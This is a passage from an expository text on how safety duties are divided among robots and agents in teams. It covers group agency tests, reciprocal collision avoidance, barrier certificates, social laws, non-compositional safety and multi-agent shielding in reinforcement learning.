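One could blame the team itself instead of dividing the blame among its members, just as people say that a company broke a promise. This seems to require that the team is an agent and not just a collection of robots and people.

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) propose a test based on behaviour in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. A group counts as an agent if a model that treats it as one decision-maker with a goal correctly predicts what it does. The members don't have to share the goal. In one common type of learning program, for example, a "critic" aims to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring, and an "actor" aims to choose actions for which the critic predicts high reward. Neither part aims at the reward itself, but Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, in a simple one-step version, the pair behaves like a single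 agent that aims at it.

The single-agent model has to predict what happens when somebody changes the members, as well as how they behave normally. Let $V$ describe what every member does and $\tau(V)$ summarise it as something the group does. Let $V^*$ be the behaviour in the single-agent model. For a change $y$ to the members, let $\omega(y)$ be the corresponding change to the single agent. The test is that

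$$P_y\big(\tau(V)\big) = P^*_{\omega(y)}\big(V^*\big)$$

for every change that $\omega$ covers. In words, changing the members and then summarising what they do must give the same probabilities as changing the single agent directly.

Anything can pass such a test trivially. Even the beam counts as an agent if its goal is to be indifferent to everything. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore also define a *non-trivial* agent, whose way of choosing changes in at least some circumstances. They prove that a group can't be one if each member keeps the same policy whatever the others' policies are and however the rest of the system works. (The proof also assumes that the single-agent model keeps all the information on which the group's choice depends.)

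Suppose each robot in the warehouse has a fixed program that tells it to help if another robot is already lifting. The robot reacts to what its camera shows, but its program stays the same if the other robots' programs change or the penalty for a blocked exit doubles. Under the conditions of the proof, three such robots do not together form a non-trivial agent. Anyone who predicts that "the team" will try harder to clear the exit when the penalty goes up will be wrong. A team whose robots revise their programs in response to each other and to the penalty might count as a non-trivial agent.

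A simulation by Jørgensen and colleagues gives reasonable evidence that whether a group behaves like one agent depends on how its members combine their decisions, as well as on the members themselves. In the simulation, 1,000 citizens of five countries voted on how much their country should pollute. The researchers then changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and predicted the new pollution levels with a model that treated each country as a single agent. When each country adopted the median of its citizens' votes, the model's error was 88.6% lower than that of a baseline that assumed no change. Under a voting system that charges citizens for the effect of their vote on others, it was 95.0% lower. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for everyone, the model did 9.3% worse than the baseline. Part of that failure may come from the difficulty of training the neural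 network that translated the changes, and the citizens' preferences were very simple.

A team can pass the behavioural test without being blameworthy, because the conditions for blame that Dybalova takes from the philosophers List and Pettit are stricter. An agent is fit to be held responsible if it faces a choice between doing something good and something bad, can judge the options, and has the control to choose between them. A team of robots could be very predictable as a single agent and still be unable to judge whether a blocked fire exit is bad. The test can still indicate whether a penalty on the team as a whole is likely to change what it does.

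People can also blame a group that is not an agent. Björnsson (2019), in *Collective responsibility and collective obligations without collective moral agents*, gives the example of people who blame their divorced parents for not keeping up a reasonable relationship. The parents are hardly a single agent, but each of them can understand the complaint and act on it. In the warehouse, so can the supervisor and whoever programmed the robots to wait for somebody else to start lifting.

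## Robots crossing paths and the division of the duty to avoid collision

In the warehouse, it was unclear how much each robot should have done about the beam. When two robots are about to collide, a designer can measure their shared duty to avoid the collision in metres per second and assign each robot a definite part of it. The robots may come from different makers and be unable to exchange messages, so each has to work out its part from its own sensor data.

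### Why two careful robots swerve back and forth

Under the simplest rule, each robot assumes that everything else will keep moving as it is now. Robot A computes its *velocity obstacle*, the set of velocities that would eventually make it hit robot B, and chooses a velocity outside that set. To compute the set, A enlarges B by its own size and treats itself as a point. Robots moving at constant velocities $v_A$ and $v_B$ will collide if a straight line from A in the direction of the relative velocity $v_A - v_B$ meets the enlarged B.

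Suppose two round robots, each with a radius of 0.3 m, drive straight at each other at 1 m/s, and their centres are 3 m apart. The relative velocity is 2 m/s, and the enlarged B has a radius of 0.6 m. By trigonometry, the smallest change in relative velocity that avoids a collision is

$$2 \times \frac{0.6}{3} = 0.4 \text{ m/s},$$

most of it sideways, with a little braking.

The rule works if B is a runaway trolley, because A must then make the whole change itself. If B is a robot with the same rule, both change velocity by 0.4 m/s in opposite directions, so their relative velocity changes by 0.8 m/s. At the next step, A calculates that B's swerve alone will prevent the collision, so A's old course is safe again. A returns to it because it leads straight to the goal. B does the same, and they are back on a collision course.

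In *Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles for Real-Time Multi-Agent Navigation*, van den Berg, Lin and Manocha (2008) show that the robots can keep switching between these two courses. This can happen even after the robots have chosen compatible sides, unlike when two people in a corridor block each other by both stepping the same way. *NH-TTC* (2019), a paper on collision avoidance for many kinds of robot, describes the result as jerky motion that lasts until the robots have passed each other.

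### Half the correction each

The remedy that van den Berg and colleagues proposed is *reciprocal* collision avoidance, in which each robot assumes that the other is making the same calculation. In a popular later version, optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA), each robot repeats three steps as it moves:

1. It measures the other robot's position and velocity.
2. It finds $u$, the smallest change in relative velocity that would keep the two apart for a chosen length of time.
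3. It changes its own velocity by at least $u/2$ and leaves the rest to the other robot, whose calculation gives $-u/2$.

The table shows the results of different contributions in the example, assuming the robots then hold their new courses. The robots touch if their centres are less than 0.6 m apart.

| A's change (m/s) | B's change (m/s) | Total (m/s) | Closest distance between centres |
|---|---|---|---|
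| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.60 m |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.30 m |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.18 m |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.60 m |

If B contributes nothing, the change in velocity falls 0.2 m/s short and the robots remain on course to collide. They may yet avoid it, because A keeps recalculating and each time contributes half of the change that is still missing. Whether this is enough depends on how much time A has, since the change needed to open up the same gap grows as the robots get closer.

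If both robots change their velocity by the full 0.4 m/s, they overcorrect and can start swerving back and forth. Changing by 0.2 m/s each prevents this. If A then returned to its old course, B's change would provide only half of what they need to avoid a collision, so A stays on its new course.

Van den Berg and colleagues prove that this works, and that the two robots pass on compatible sides, if each robot picks the acceptable velocity closest to its current one. But in an exactly head-on meeting, the acceptable velocities to the left and right are equally close, so the robots still need a convention such as veering right.

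The proofs also hold for unequal shares that add up to one. A loaded forklift could take a quarter of the change and a small cart three quarters, as in the last row of the table. Both robots have to use the same division, though. If they don't exchange messages, either a designer has to fix the division in advance or both robots have to derive it from something they can observe.

Van den Berg and colleagues tested their method on hundreds of simulated agents. Snape, van den Berg and colleagues applied a variant to iRobot machines that worked without central coordination or communication. *3-D Reciprocal Collision Avoidance on Physical Quadrotor Helicopters with On-Board Sensing* (2014) applied ORCA to small four-rotor helicopters. Robots can still move awkwardly even when they all follow the rule. In one case in *NH-TTC*, a lone robot using ORCA hung back until the two robots facing it had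 gone around it.

### A safety margin that two robots keep together

Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2017), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Collisions-Free Multirobot Systems*, object that methods based on velocity obstacles assume a robot can change its velocity instantly. Their own method controls acceleration. It uses a *control barrier function*, a measure $h$ of how far the robots are from danger, which must never fall below zero. For two robots,

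$$h = \sqrt{2(a_1 + a_2)(d - D)} - c ,$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the hardest accelerations the robots can manage, $d$ is the distance between them, $D$ is the smallest distance allowed and $c$ is the speed at which they are approaching each other. The square root is the highest approach speed from which they could still avoid coming closer than $D$ if both braked as hard as possible. So $h$ is the amount of approach speed they have in reserve.

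A robot that waited until $h$ reached zero would have to brake with full force. The method therefore also limits how fast $h$ may shrink:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \geq -\gamma h^3 .$$

The number $\gamma$ sets how fast a robot may use up the margin $h$. With $\gamma = 1$ and a margin of 0.4 m/s, $h$ may fall by at most 0.064 m/s per second. At half that margin, it may fall only one eighth as fast, and at zero it may not fall at all. If the robots start with $h$ at or above zero and keep to the limit, $h$ never becomes negative.

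This limit restricts how hard the two robots may accelerate towards each other. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be their accelerations towards each other and $b$ the most that the limit allows for the pair, so that $x_1 + x_2 \leq b$. Wang and colleagues split this into one limit for each robot:

$$x_1 \leq \frac{a_1}{a_1 + a_2}\, b, \qquad x_2 \leq \frac{a_2}{a_1 + a_2}\, b .$$

The two limits add up to the limit for the pair, so the pair is safe if each robot keeps to its own limit. When $b$ is positive, the more agile robot may accelerate more. When $b$ is negative, the robots have to slow their approach, and the more agile one has to do more of the slowing.

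Each robot's ordinary program proposes an acceleration, and a guard replaces it with the closest one that satisfies the limits for every nearby robot. If there is no danger, the guard changes nothing. Because each limit applies to a pair of robots, the limits can't cap a total for the whole team, such as the combined weight of the robots on a floor.

### What happens if one robot does not brake

*Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (Wang, Ames and Egerstedt, 2016) uses a variant of this split for small Khepera robots, which can accelerate at up to 2 m/s², and a larger Magellan robot, which can accelerate at only up to 0.5 m/s². In a pair with one of each, the Khepera's share is 80% and the Magellan's is 20%.

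Suppose the two robots have 0.2 m to spare and are approaching each other at 1 m/s. The formula gives $\sqrt{2 \times 2.5 \times 0.2} - 1 = 0$, so they are only just safe. If both brake fully, they stop approaching each other after 0.2 m. If only the Khepera brakes, it needs 0.25 m, which a little extra clearance would cover. If only the Magellan brakes, it needs 1 m, five times the space available. Giving the more agile robot most of the duty is efficient, but it makes a failure by that robot much more dangerous.

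A robot also has to know how hard the other can brake. Wang and colleagues prove that the pair stays safe if neither robot overestimates the other's braking ability. Each can therefore start with the lowest plausible estimate and raise it when it observes the other accelerating harder. They also prove that robots can use different values of $\gamma$ without endangering each other. In a simulation, a robot with a large $\gamma$ drove straight to its goal while the other moved around it, and the researchers compare this to traffic giving way to an ambulance.

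In the experiment, three Kheperas and the Magellan started at the corners of a rectangle and swapped places diagonally. The Kheperas turned aside while the Magellan kept going, and all four arrived. In the 2017 paper, Wang and colleagues had eight Kheperas swap places in a confined area and five travel in formation among obstacles. *Safe Certificate-Based Maneuvers for Teams of Quadrotors Using Differential Flatness* (Wang, Ames and Egerstedt, 2017) extended the method to five flying robots. *The Robotarium* (2016) describes ten small robots swapping places in a laboratory that outsiders can use remotely, where the guard protects the robots from users' faulty programs.

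These tests show that the method works on real machines, and several deliberately put the robots on collision courses. But every robot ran the same kind of guard. In the test with the Magellan, a motion-capture system also tracked every robot's position, which provided much better information than a warehouse robot would have.

Dividing the duty among the robots also makes the calculation faster. With 100 simulated robots, one central computer needed 238 milliseconds for each update, while a robot that considered only its neighbours needed 8. However, the robots that divided the duty had to start avoiding each other earlier and took longer to get through a crowd.

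### Robots that are safe but stuck

A robot with several neighbours may have no acceleration that satisfies all its limits at once. Wang and colleagues then have it brake to a standstill, and they use a stricter margin so that braking is always safe. In a simulation with two robots, the guard interfered for 5.4 seconds with the stricter margin and 4.5 seconds with the standard one.

Braking doesn't solve *deadlock*, in which a robot stands still although its program tells it to move. Suppose two robots meet head-on and stop. Each is programmed to go forward, but the guard forbids it, and the closest permitted acceleration is zero. Neither will ever move, even though $h$ is not negative and both are keeping to their limits. The three identical robots in the hall also got stuck, but that was because they kept changing their decisions at the same time, whereas in a deadlock nothing changes.

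Wang and colleagues distinguish three kinds of deadlock. One limit may directly oppose the robot's desired direction, two limits may trap it in a corner, or it may have no permitted acceleration. For the first kind, they shift the robot's desired direction slightly to its left. For the second, they loosen the limit on the left and tighten the one on the right. The robots then circle clockwise around each other until they are free. The shift has to be the same for every robot, because random shifts could leave them pushing against each other.

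The researchers prove that this gets a robot moving again in the first two cases. It does not help in the third, and robots can also keep moving without making progress. A proof that robots will not collide therefore does not guarantee that they will finish their work. A stopped machine can also be a hazard to others, as when robotaxis blocked streets in San Francisco in December 2025.

### Learning how people divide the duty

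Drivers don't usually split the duty to avoid a collision equally, since the one who reaches a junction second usually gives way more. *Improved Obstacle Avoidance for Autonomous Robots with ORCA-FLC* (2025) calls it unrealistic to assume that robots always share the duty equally. It proposes a controller that sets a robot's share at each moment from the obstacle's speed, acceleration and distance. If two robots each set their own share this way, the shares would still need to add up to at least one.

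Other researchers learn the shares from recordings of people. Cosner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving*, inferred unequal shares from driving data, both to control automated cars and to analyse accidents. Remy, Fridovich-Keil and Leung (2024), in *Learning responsibility allocations for multi-agent interactions*, define an agent's responsibility as its willingness to depart from what it wants to do. If $u_i^{\text{want}}$ is what agent $i$ would do alone and $u_i$ is what it actually does, their model chooses the actions that minimise

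$$\sum_i w_i \,\lVert u_i - u_i^{\text{want}} \rVert^2$$

while respecting the limit on the safety margin. (The full version has small extra terms that keep the problem solvable.) An agent with a large weight $w_i$ changes little, so it has little responsibility. If two robots need a total change of 0.4 m/s and have weights of 0.25 and 0.75, the first changes by 0.3 and the second by 0.1.

The researchers learn the weights by running this calculation in reverse. They assume what each driver would have done on an empty road, use the model to predict what the drivers did in each other's presence, and adjust the weights until the predictions match the recordings as closely as possible.

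The weights in this model are fixed for a given situation, although people in the same situation act differently. If one of two drivers makes 80% of the correction in half of their meetings and 20% in the other half, the average is an equal split, which never happened. Remy, Chang and Leung (2026), in *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions*, therefore train a model that gives a probability for each possible division. On artificial data with a pattern much like this one, the model recovered both divisions.

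The researchers then took about 30,000 data points from five minutes of drone recordings of one busy junction. The model took as input the previous three seconds of movement for up to six cars at a time. Nobody can observe a driver's true share of the duty to avoid collision, so the researchers tested how well the estimated shares predicted where cars would go in the next second.

| Method | Average error | Predictions off by more than 1 m |
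|---|---|---|
| Every car does what it would do alone | 0.41 m | 49.3% |
| Learned shares, five versions | 0.18–0.22 m | 8.7–10.1% |
| Direct prediction without shares | 0.14 m | 1.3% |

The shares clearly capture something about how drivers react to each other. In one scene, a car that had just arrived took on more of the duty as it approached a car that was already waiting, as one would expect. But the accuracy scores are weak evidence that the shares are right, because the two versions with the smallest average errors, out of five, learned to give every car the same weight in every scene. They probably learned this because most cars were driving at a steady speed.

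Such shares are also hard to use for controlling a robot. The model took almost half a second per calculation, during which a car at 10 m/s travels 4.6 m. A distribution of shares also doesn't determine who yields in a particular meeting. If two robots each took 80% or 20% with equal probability, both would take 20% in a quarter of their meetings and leave 60% of the correction undone. Finally, the model learns from what drivers do, which isn't always what they should do. At a junction where aggressive drivers push in and others brake for them, it will learn to assign the responsibility to those who brake.

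### When one of the two is a person

Remy and colleagues studied cars and left pedestrians and cyclists to future work. A person in a corridor has not agreed to any division of the duty, and may be reading a phone, carrying a box or unable to move quickly. If a person replaces one of the two robots in the example, the remaining robot can avoid a collision without the person's help by making the whole change of 0.4 m/s, but if it makes only half the change, it depends on the person for the rest. A collision is also likely to hurt the person more than it damages the robot. These are good reasons to give the robot the whole duty when people are near, although it may still fail to avoid a collision if the person steps into its new path.

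The cost is that the robot becomes very slow in crowded places. Suppose its duty is to be at a standstill before it touches someone who keeps walking straight at it at 1.4 m/s. If the robot moves at speed $v$ and brakes at 0.5 m/s², it takes $2v$ seconds to stop. In that time it covers $v^2$ metres and the person covers $2.8v$, so it needs a clear space of

$$v^2 + 2.8v \text{ metres.}$$

At 1 m/s this comes to 3.8 m, which is feasible in a quiet corridor. In a station hall, the robot can go no faster than 0.32 m/s when the nearest person is 1 m away, or 0.17 m/s when they are 0.5 m away, and at those speeds it would be an obstacle itself. People who learn that it always stops also have less reason to make room for it, so it might take a very long time to cross the hall.

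Better brakes would help, as would a robot too light and soft to hurt anyone. Designers could also adapt the method that Wang and colleagues use for unknown braking limits. The robot would assume at first that the person will do nothing to avoid a collision, and would speed up only once it detected the person making way. This is a reasonable compromise, but it is less safe than giving the robot the whole duty throughout, because a person who has begun to step aside may stop.

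### Traffic rules instead of shares

Robots that meet head-on need to agree on a side, and robots in a deadlock need to turn the same way. A fixed convention can settle both and prevent many conflicts from arising. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, considered a plan for about 100 robots in a building at Stanford University, each programmed by a different member of the department. No one person could foresee every encounter, and robots that negotiated each one might spend nearly all their time doing so. They proposed *social laws*, restrictions that a designer sets in advance and every programmer can rely on. For example, if all robots keep to the right of the path, none will meet head-on.

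A law that prevents collisions can make robots' trips much longer. On a square grid, robots without sensors can avoid collisions by all following a single winding route through every square. On a grid of 100 by 100 squares, a robot must then make 9,999 moves to reach the square just behind it. If robots can detect others on neighbouring squares, a more elaborate law allows much shorter trips. It has one-way lanes, gives priority at junctions to whichever robot arrives first, and sets special rules for the blocks between the lanes. A trip that would take a lone robot 100 steps then takes about 300, if there are few robots for the size of the grid.

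Shoham and Tennenholtz warn that the simple rule of giving way to a robot on the right quickly leads to deadlock. For example, if four robots reach a crossroads together, each has another on its right, and all four wait. Wang and colleagues also describe their remedy for deadlock as giving way to the right, but their robots move aside instead of waiting.

Shoham and Tennenholtz call a law *useful* if every agent can always get from any important state to any other, such as from the loading bay to the charger, whatever the other agents lawfully do. A law with too few restrictions may let other agents block the way, and one with too many may forbid the trip. They prove that finding a useful law is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed law quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case.

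The proof translates 3-SAT, a logic puzzle, into a search for laws. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies every condition in a list, such as "$x$ or $y$ or not $z$". Each condition becomes a step on the agent's route, which the agent can pass by any of three actions, one for each term. The action for "$x$" works only if the law forbids the action for "not $x$", and vice versa. A law that lets the agent complete the route therefore gives a solution to the puzzle, so a fast way to find useful laws would be a fast way to solve 3-SAT.

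The difficulty of finding a useful law is less discouraging because the designer has to find it only once, before the robots start work, and people came up with keeping right without any search. The problem also becomes manageable if an agent's state consists of a few separate components, such as position, direction and arm height, and only a few laws affect each of them. *Minimal Social Laws* (Fitoussi and Tennenholtz, 1998) proposes choosing, among useful laws, one that restricts the agents as little as possible, so that each robot has more room to adapt when its goals or abilities change.

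Shoham and Tennenholtz assumed that every agent obeys the law. Tennenholtz (1998) points out that when agents have different designers, following a given law may be irrational for some of them. A keep-right rule avoids this problem, because a robot that drives on the left among robots that keep right mostly endangers itself. The more elaborate grid law is vulnerable because at one point it requires a robot to wait for more than 200 time steps on a 100 by 100 grid. A designer who leaves out the wait gets a faster robot while the others bear the risk.

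## Dangers that arise only from agents' combined actions

A goods lift can carry 500 kg. Three robots that weigh 200 kg each have the rule "do not enter if you exceed the limit". Each compares only its own weight with the limit and drives in, so the lift holds 600 kg even though every robot has followed its rule. Limits on pairs of robots, like those that prevent collisions, would not prevent the overload either, because any two of these robots together weigh only 400 kg.

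A designer could divide the lift's weight limit equally among the three robots, giving each about 167 kg. This keeps the total within the limit, but each robot weighs 200 kg, so none could ever enter. The rule could instead require each robot to add its own weight to the weight already in the lift. This works if the robots arrive one at a time, since the third finds 400 kg inside and stays out. But if robots 2 and 3 arrive together while only robot 1 is inside, each calculates a total of 400 kg and both enter, bringing the actual total to 600 kg.

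Having robots reserve one of two places in the lift would solve both problems. The lift's controller handles one request at a time, as the Mars crew's directory did when members volunteered to lead, so it gives places to two robots and makes the third wait. But the number of places has to allow for the robots' loads, because two robots carrying 60 kg each weigh 520 kg in total. It would be safer for each robot to reserve enough kilograms for itself and its load.

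### Safe apart, unsafe together

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves a general version of this for agents that combine their capabilities. A capability is anything an agent can do or obtain, such as access to a database, and rules specify which capabilities together produce another. Let $cl(A)$ be everything that agents can reach by starting with the capabilities in $A$ and applying the rules any number of times. Then $A$ is safe when $cl(A)$ contains nothing from $F$, the set of forbidden results.

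The smallest example has two capabilities, $u_1$ and $u_2$, one forbidden result, $f$, and one rule:

$$\{u_1, u_2\} \to f .$$

An agent with only $u_1$ cannot apply the rule, so $cl(\{u_1\}) = \{u_1\}$, and the same is true of an agent with only $u_2$. Each agent is safe alone, but the two together are unsafe because $cl(\{u_1, u_2\}) = \{u_1, u_2, f\}$. For instance, $u_1$ could be reading a company's customer records, $u_2$ posting on its public website, and $f$ publishing the records.

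The lift example depends on a rule with more than one input. The rule has three, because an overload requires all three robots to be inside. If every rule had a single input, each forbidden result would follow through a chain of rules from one starting capability, and the agent with that capability could reach the result alone.

The mathematics is simple, and Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied dangerous combinations of permissions for decades. Spera aims to apply the idea to AI systems that developers assemble from separately tested parts, and concludes that any such system has "no formal guarantee of system-level safety", however carefully its developers design the parts. This conclusion goes too far, because the theorem shows that some collections of safe agents are unsafe, not that separate checks can never be enough. Under the equal split, each robot's check of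 its own weight keeps the total within the team's limit, although it makes the lift useless. Separate checks are enough if somebody has shown beforehand that the individual limits add up to the team's limit.

Checking the whole combination can also work. Spera proves that a team is unsafe exactly when its pooled capabilities include a *minimal unsafe set*, an unsafe set that becomes safe if any one member is removed. The lift has only one such set, which consists of all three robots. Spera proposes listing these sets in advance and checking each new team against the list.

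The paper states that even deciding whether a given set belongs on the list of minimal unsafe sets is coNP-complete, which would mean that no fast method is known. This seems to be a mistake. A program can work out what the set leads to, then repeat the calculation with each member left out in turn, and each calculation is fast. The length of the list can cause trouble, however. If a forbidden result needs 20 ingredients and each can come from either of two capabilities, there are more than a million minimal unsafe sets. Checking one particular team doesn't require the list, because a program can pool the team's capabilities and apply the rules directly.

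It is harder to know what the rules are, because someone must first realise that access to the records and access to the website together make a leak possible. Spera examined 900 recorded tasks from two public collections, in which AI agents used several tools, and found that 42.6% contained a step that needed several things at once. These were ordinary dependencies, not dangers, so the figure shows only that rules with several conditions are common. Much of the count also relied on an automatic method of finding dependencies, and Spera had not yet repeated the count on two further collections.

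The model also assumes that teammates share everything. If the agent that reads the records can't pass them to the agent that posts on the website, their capabilities never combine. Preventing agents from exchanging data is therefore a possible safeguard, at least when their work doesn't require it.

### What a guard can enforce

A guard must cover the whole team to prevent a dangerous combination of actions. *Practical Run-Time Norm Enforcement with Bounded Lookahead* (Alechina, Bulling and colleagues, 2015) defines a guard as a function that takes everything that has happened so far and returns the set of states that are allowed next. A state can describe all the agents at once, so the guard can exclude a state such as "all three robots in the lift".

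A guard enforces a norm if it permits only courses of events that comply with the norm and always leaves at least one option open. Enforcement is *perfect* if the guard also permits every course of events that complies. A guard that keeps all robots out of the lift enforces the weight limit, but not perfectly.

Alechina and colleagues prove that a guard can perfectly enforce norms that require something to always be true, such as "the load never exceeds 500 kg", provided the guard can look far enough ahead.

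No guard can perfectly enforce the norm "Robot 3 must eventually go upstairs", even with unlimited computing power. Suppose that at each step robot 3 can either wait or go up. If the guard always permits another step of waiting, the robot can wait forever, which breaks the norm. If the guard forbids waiting after the tenth step, the robot can't wait and go up at the twelfth, which would have complied. Any later deadline has the same problem, because a robot that has waited for any finite time can still comply by going up afterwards.

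A designer can accept imperfect enforcement and set a deadline, which is usually what people want anyway. The duty to help a fallen person also needs a deadline. Without one, a robot that stands still has not broken the duty at any point, so a guard has no particular step to forbid and there is no violation to penalize afterward.

A guard can only remove options, even when the rule has a deadline. For example, if robot 3 has a flat battery, it can't go upstairs even if the guard forbids it to wait.

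### What limited lookahead costs

A guard that looks only a few steps ahead may permit a move that is harmless now but leaves no safe move later. Suppose two robots are staying in the lift and the third is at a junction. The third robot can take either a ramp or a conveyor belt, which it cannot leave and which carries it into the lift at the third step. A guard that looks two steps ahead permits the belt because the robot would not yet have reached the lift. One step later, the guard can detect the coming overload, but the robot is already on the belt. If the guard had looked three steps ahead at the junction, it would have permitted only the ramp.

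Alechina and colleagues use an abstract example with the same structure, in which looking two steps ahead fails and three is enough. In other systems the guard may have to look much further, up to the length of the longest route that never visits the same state twice. Limits on pairs of robots can lead to a similar trap. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) describes "leaky corners", positions in which a robot can still avoid any one neighbour but not all of them at once.

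One step of lookahead is enough, for example, if the agents can always stay safely as they are. The guard then only has to check that the next state is safe, because the agents can wait if it isn't. This suits slow robots with good brakes, but not aircraft or cars on a motorway.

The other way is to compute in advance every state from which a violation is inevitable. The guard then only has to check whether the next state is on this list. For the conveyor, the list would include the robot's first position on the belt. Alechina and colleagues give an algorithm whose running time grows with the number of states times the number of possible moves between them. That is feasible for one robot, but a team has a state for every combination of its robots' states. If each robot can be in 100 positions, three robots have a million combinations and ten have $10^{20}$.

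### One shield for the whole team

A *shield* is a guard that a program computes from a formal safety requirement. Researchers often use shields in reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error from rewards. These agents need protection while they learn because some of the actions they try are dangerous.

Heavy penalties may not be enough to prevent collisions. ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021) tested them in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, using two agents that had to cross small grid maps. With a basic learning method, raising the penalty did not guarantee an end to collisions, and on two of the four maps the agents learned to give up on reaching their destinations to avoid the penalty. With a better method, the agents soon collided rarely, but they still collided sometimes.

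The researchers then built a central shield, which checks the combination of what all agents are about to do, called the *joint action*. If the joint action is unsafe, the shield substitutes a safe one that changes as few agents' choices as possible. To compute the shield, a program treats safety as a game against the environment and finds all states from which the agents can stay safe whatever the environment does. At the lift, three robots that can each enter or stay out have $2^3 = 8$ joint actions. A central shield would permit seven of them and, if all three robots tried to enter, would hold one back.

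A central shield becomes impractical because joint actions multiply. On the grid maps, each agent could stay where it was or move up, down, left or right. Two agents have $5^2 = 25$ joint actions, and ten have

$$5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625$$

in every state. The number of states multiplies as well. In 2021 the researchers could not compute a central shield for more than two agents on these maps.

They therefore also divided the map into blocks and gave each block its own shield. An agent at a border must request to leave one shield and join the next, and it stays where it is unless both shields accept. Four agents with these regional shields had no collisions in 20,000 rounds of training. Without shields, the agents had about 207 collisions in one test and 14,419 in another. But agents with regional shields sometimes lost time at the borders.

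Regional shields work for the lift because everything that counts towards its limit is in one place. They would not work for a cap on the total electricity used by all the robots in a building, since no region contains all the robots. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling also object that regional shields save little computation unless very few agents ever interact (*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, 2024).

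### A shield for each robot

A designer can instead give each robot a shield that restricts only that robot's actions. The simplest such shield allows an action only if it is safe whatever the other robots do. No robot is then allowed to enter the lift, because the other two might enter as well. The equal split has the same result.

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) solves a two-agent version of this problem with promises, which are restrictions that one agent's shield enforces and the other shields can rely on. For example, if robot 3's shield keeps it out of the lift, robots 1 and 2 can use the lift freely.

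The table compares the methods for one decision by three robots outside an empty lift.

| Method | Permitted joint actions, out of 8 | Is an overload possible? | Must robots communicate at the lift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each robot compares its own weight with 500 kg | 8 | Yes | No |
| Each robot allows for anything the others might do | 1 | No | No |
| Robot 3 promises to stay out | 4 | No | No |
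| Central shield, or two places to reserve | 7 | No | Yes |

Separate shields can allow at most four safe joint actions. If every robot's shield let it enter, all three could enter at once, so at least one shield has to bar its robot outright. This rules out three other safe joint actions, which the robots could use if they communicated. The bar on robot 3 need not be permanent. It could last only until the lift comes back empty, if robot 3 can detect when that happens.

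When agents rely on each other's promises, the designer has to decide which agents may rely on which. Brorholt and colleagues describe a convoy in which each car must stay more than 0 and less than 200 m behind the car in front. A car can control that distance but cannot stop the car behind from hitting it. After a crash, both cars stop and can no longer control their distance to the car in front. No shield can therefore protect a car that has to allow for anything the car behind might do.

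Each car's shield is therefore designed on the assumption that the car behind will not hit it, and the shield of the car behind guarantees this. The last car has no car behind it and needs no assumption, so the guarantees can be established one car at a time, from the back of the convoy to the front.

Computing a separate shield for each agent is far easier than computing one central shield. Brorholt and colleagues tried to compute a central shield for a convoy of three cars, two of them controlled by agents, and gave up after 12 hours with less than 3% done. When they reduced the maximum distance from 200 m to 50 m, the central shield took 78 minutes and the separate shields took 3 seconds. At 200 m, one car's shield took 6.5 seconds, and the same shield worked for all nine controlled cars in a convoy of ten. The shielded cars had no safety violations in the tests.

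The researchers had to choose the promises themselves, a task they call "an art". In a convoy the choice is fairly obvious because each car mainly has to deal with the one in front.

### Promises that depend on each other

The method of Brorholt and colleagues arranges the agents in an order and lets each rely only on those before it. This excludes, with good reason, teams in which two robots rely on each other. Suppose robot 1 promises to keep to its side of a corridor as long as robot 2 does the same, and robot 2 makes the matching promise. If both drive down the middle, neither has broken its promise, because each promise applied only while the other robot kept to its side.

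Adalat and colleagues allow mutual promises but check them all together. They call a set of promises, one for each agent, a *contract*. A program certifies it as follows:

1. It checks that the promises together imply the team's safety requirement.
2. It lists every possible state of the team and its surroundings, along with a record of whether each agent is still keeping its promise.
3. It deletes every state in which an agent has broken a promise.
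4. For each remaining state, it looks for a list of permitted actions for each agent such that any combination of choices from these lists leads to another remaining state. If there are no such lists, it deletes the state. It repeats this step until it has nothing more to delete.
5. It certifies the contract if the starting state is still there.

The two robots in the corridor would fail at step 1, because their conditional promises do not imply that they will avoid each other. If each robot instead promises unconditionally to keep to its own side, the contract can pass. Adalat and colleagues prove that a team with a certified contract stays safe as long as every agent chooses from its own list. The agents need not communicate while they act, but each must be able to work out its list from what it can observe.

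One test task shows why a contract between the agents is useful. A runner has to pass through two doors, and each door stays open only while a helper stands on a pressure plate. Until the runner reaches the goal, it must always have a way back. A shield that allows for anything the helpers might do has to keep the runner out of both doorways, because a helper could step off its plate at any time. The contract requires the helpers to stay on their plates until the runner reaches the goal, so the runner can go through.

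The program also searches for contracts automatically, generating many sets of promises and keeping those it can certify. During training, the agents try out the certified contracts and increasingly use the ones that bring the highest reward. Because they choose only among certified contracts, seeking reward cannot lead them to an unsafe one.

Adalat and colleagues tested the method on six tasks and compared 15 variants of learning algorithms. In three tasks, separate shields without promises could not meet the safety requirement. In the other three, contracts raised the reward towards that of a team under central control. The program certified few of the candidate contracts as usable, 22 of 12,001 in a convoy task and 390 of 4,097 in a task where agents have to collect food together.

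None of the six tasks had more than three controlled agents. The certification still covers the states of the whole team, so with ten robots it could become as impractical as a central shield. The convoy method avoids this because each car's shield covers only what that car can observe. For now, the choice seems to be between ordered promises, which have worked for nine agents, and mutual promises, which suit more kinds of teamwork but have worked only in very small teams.

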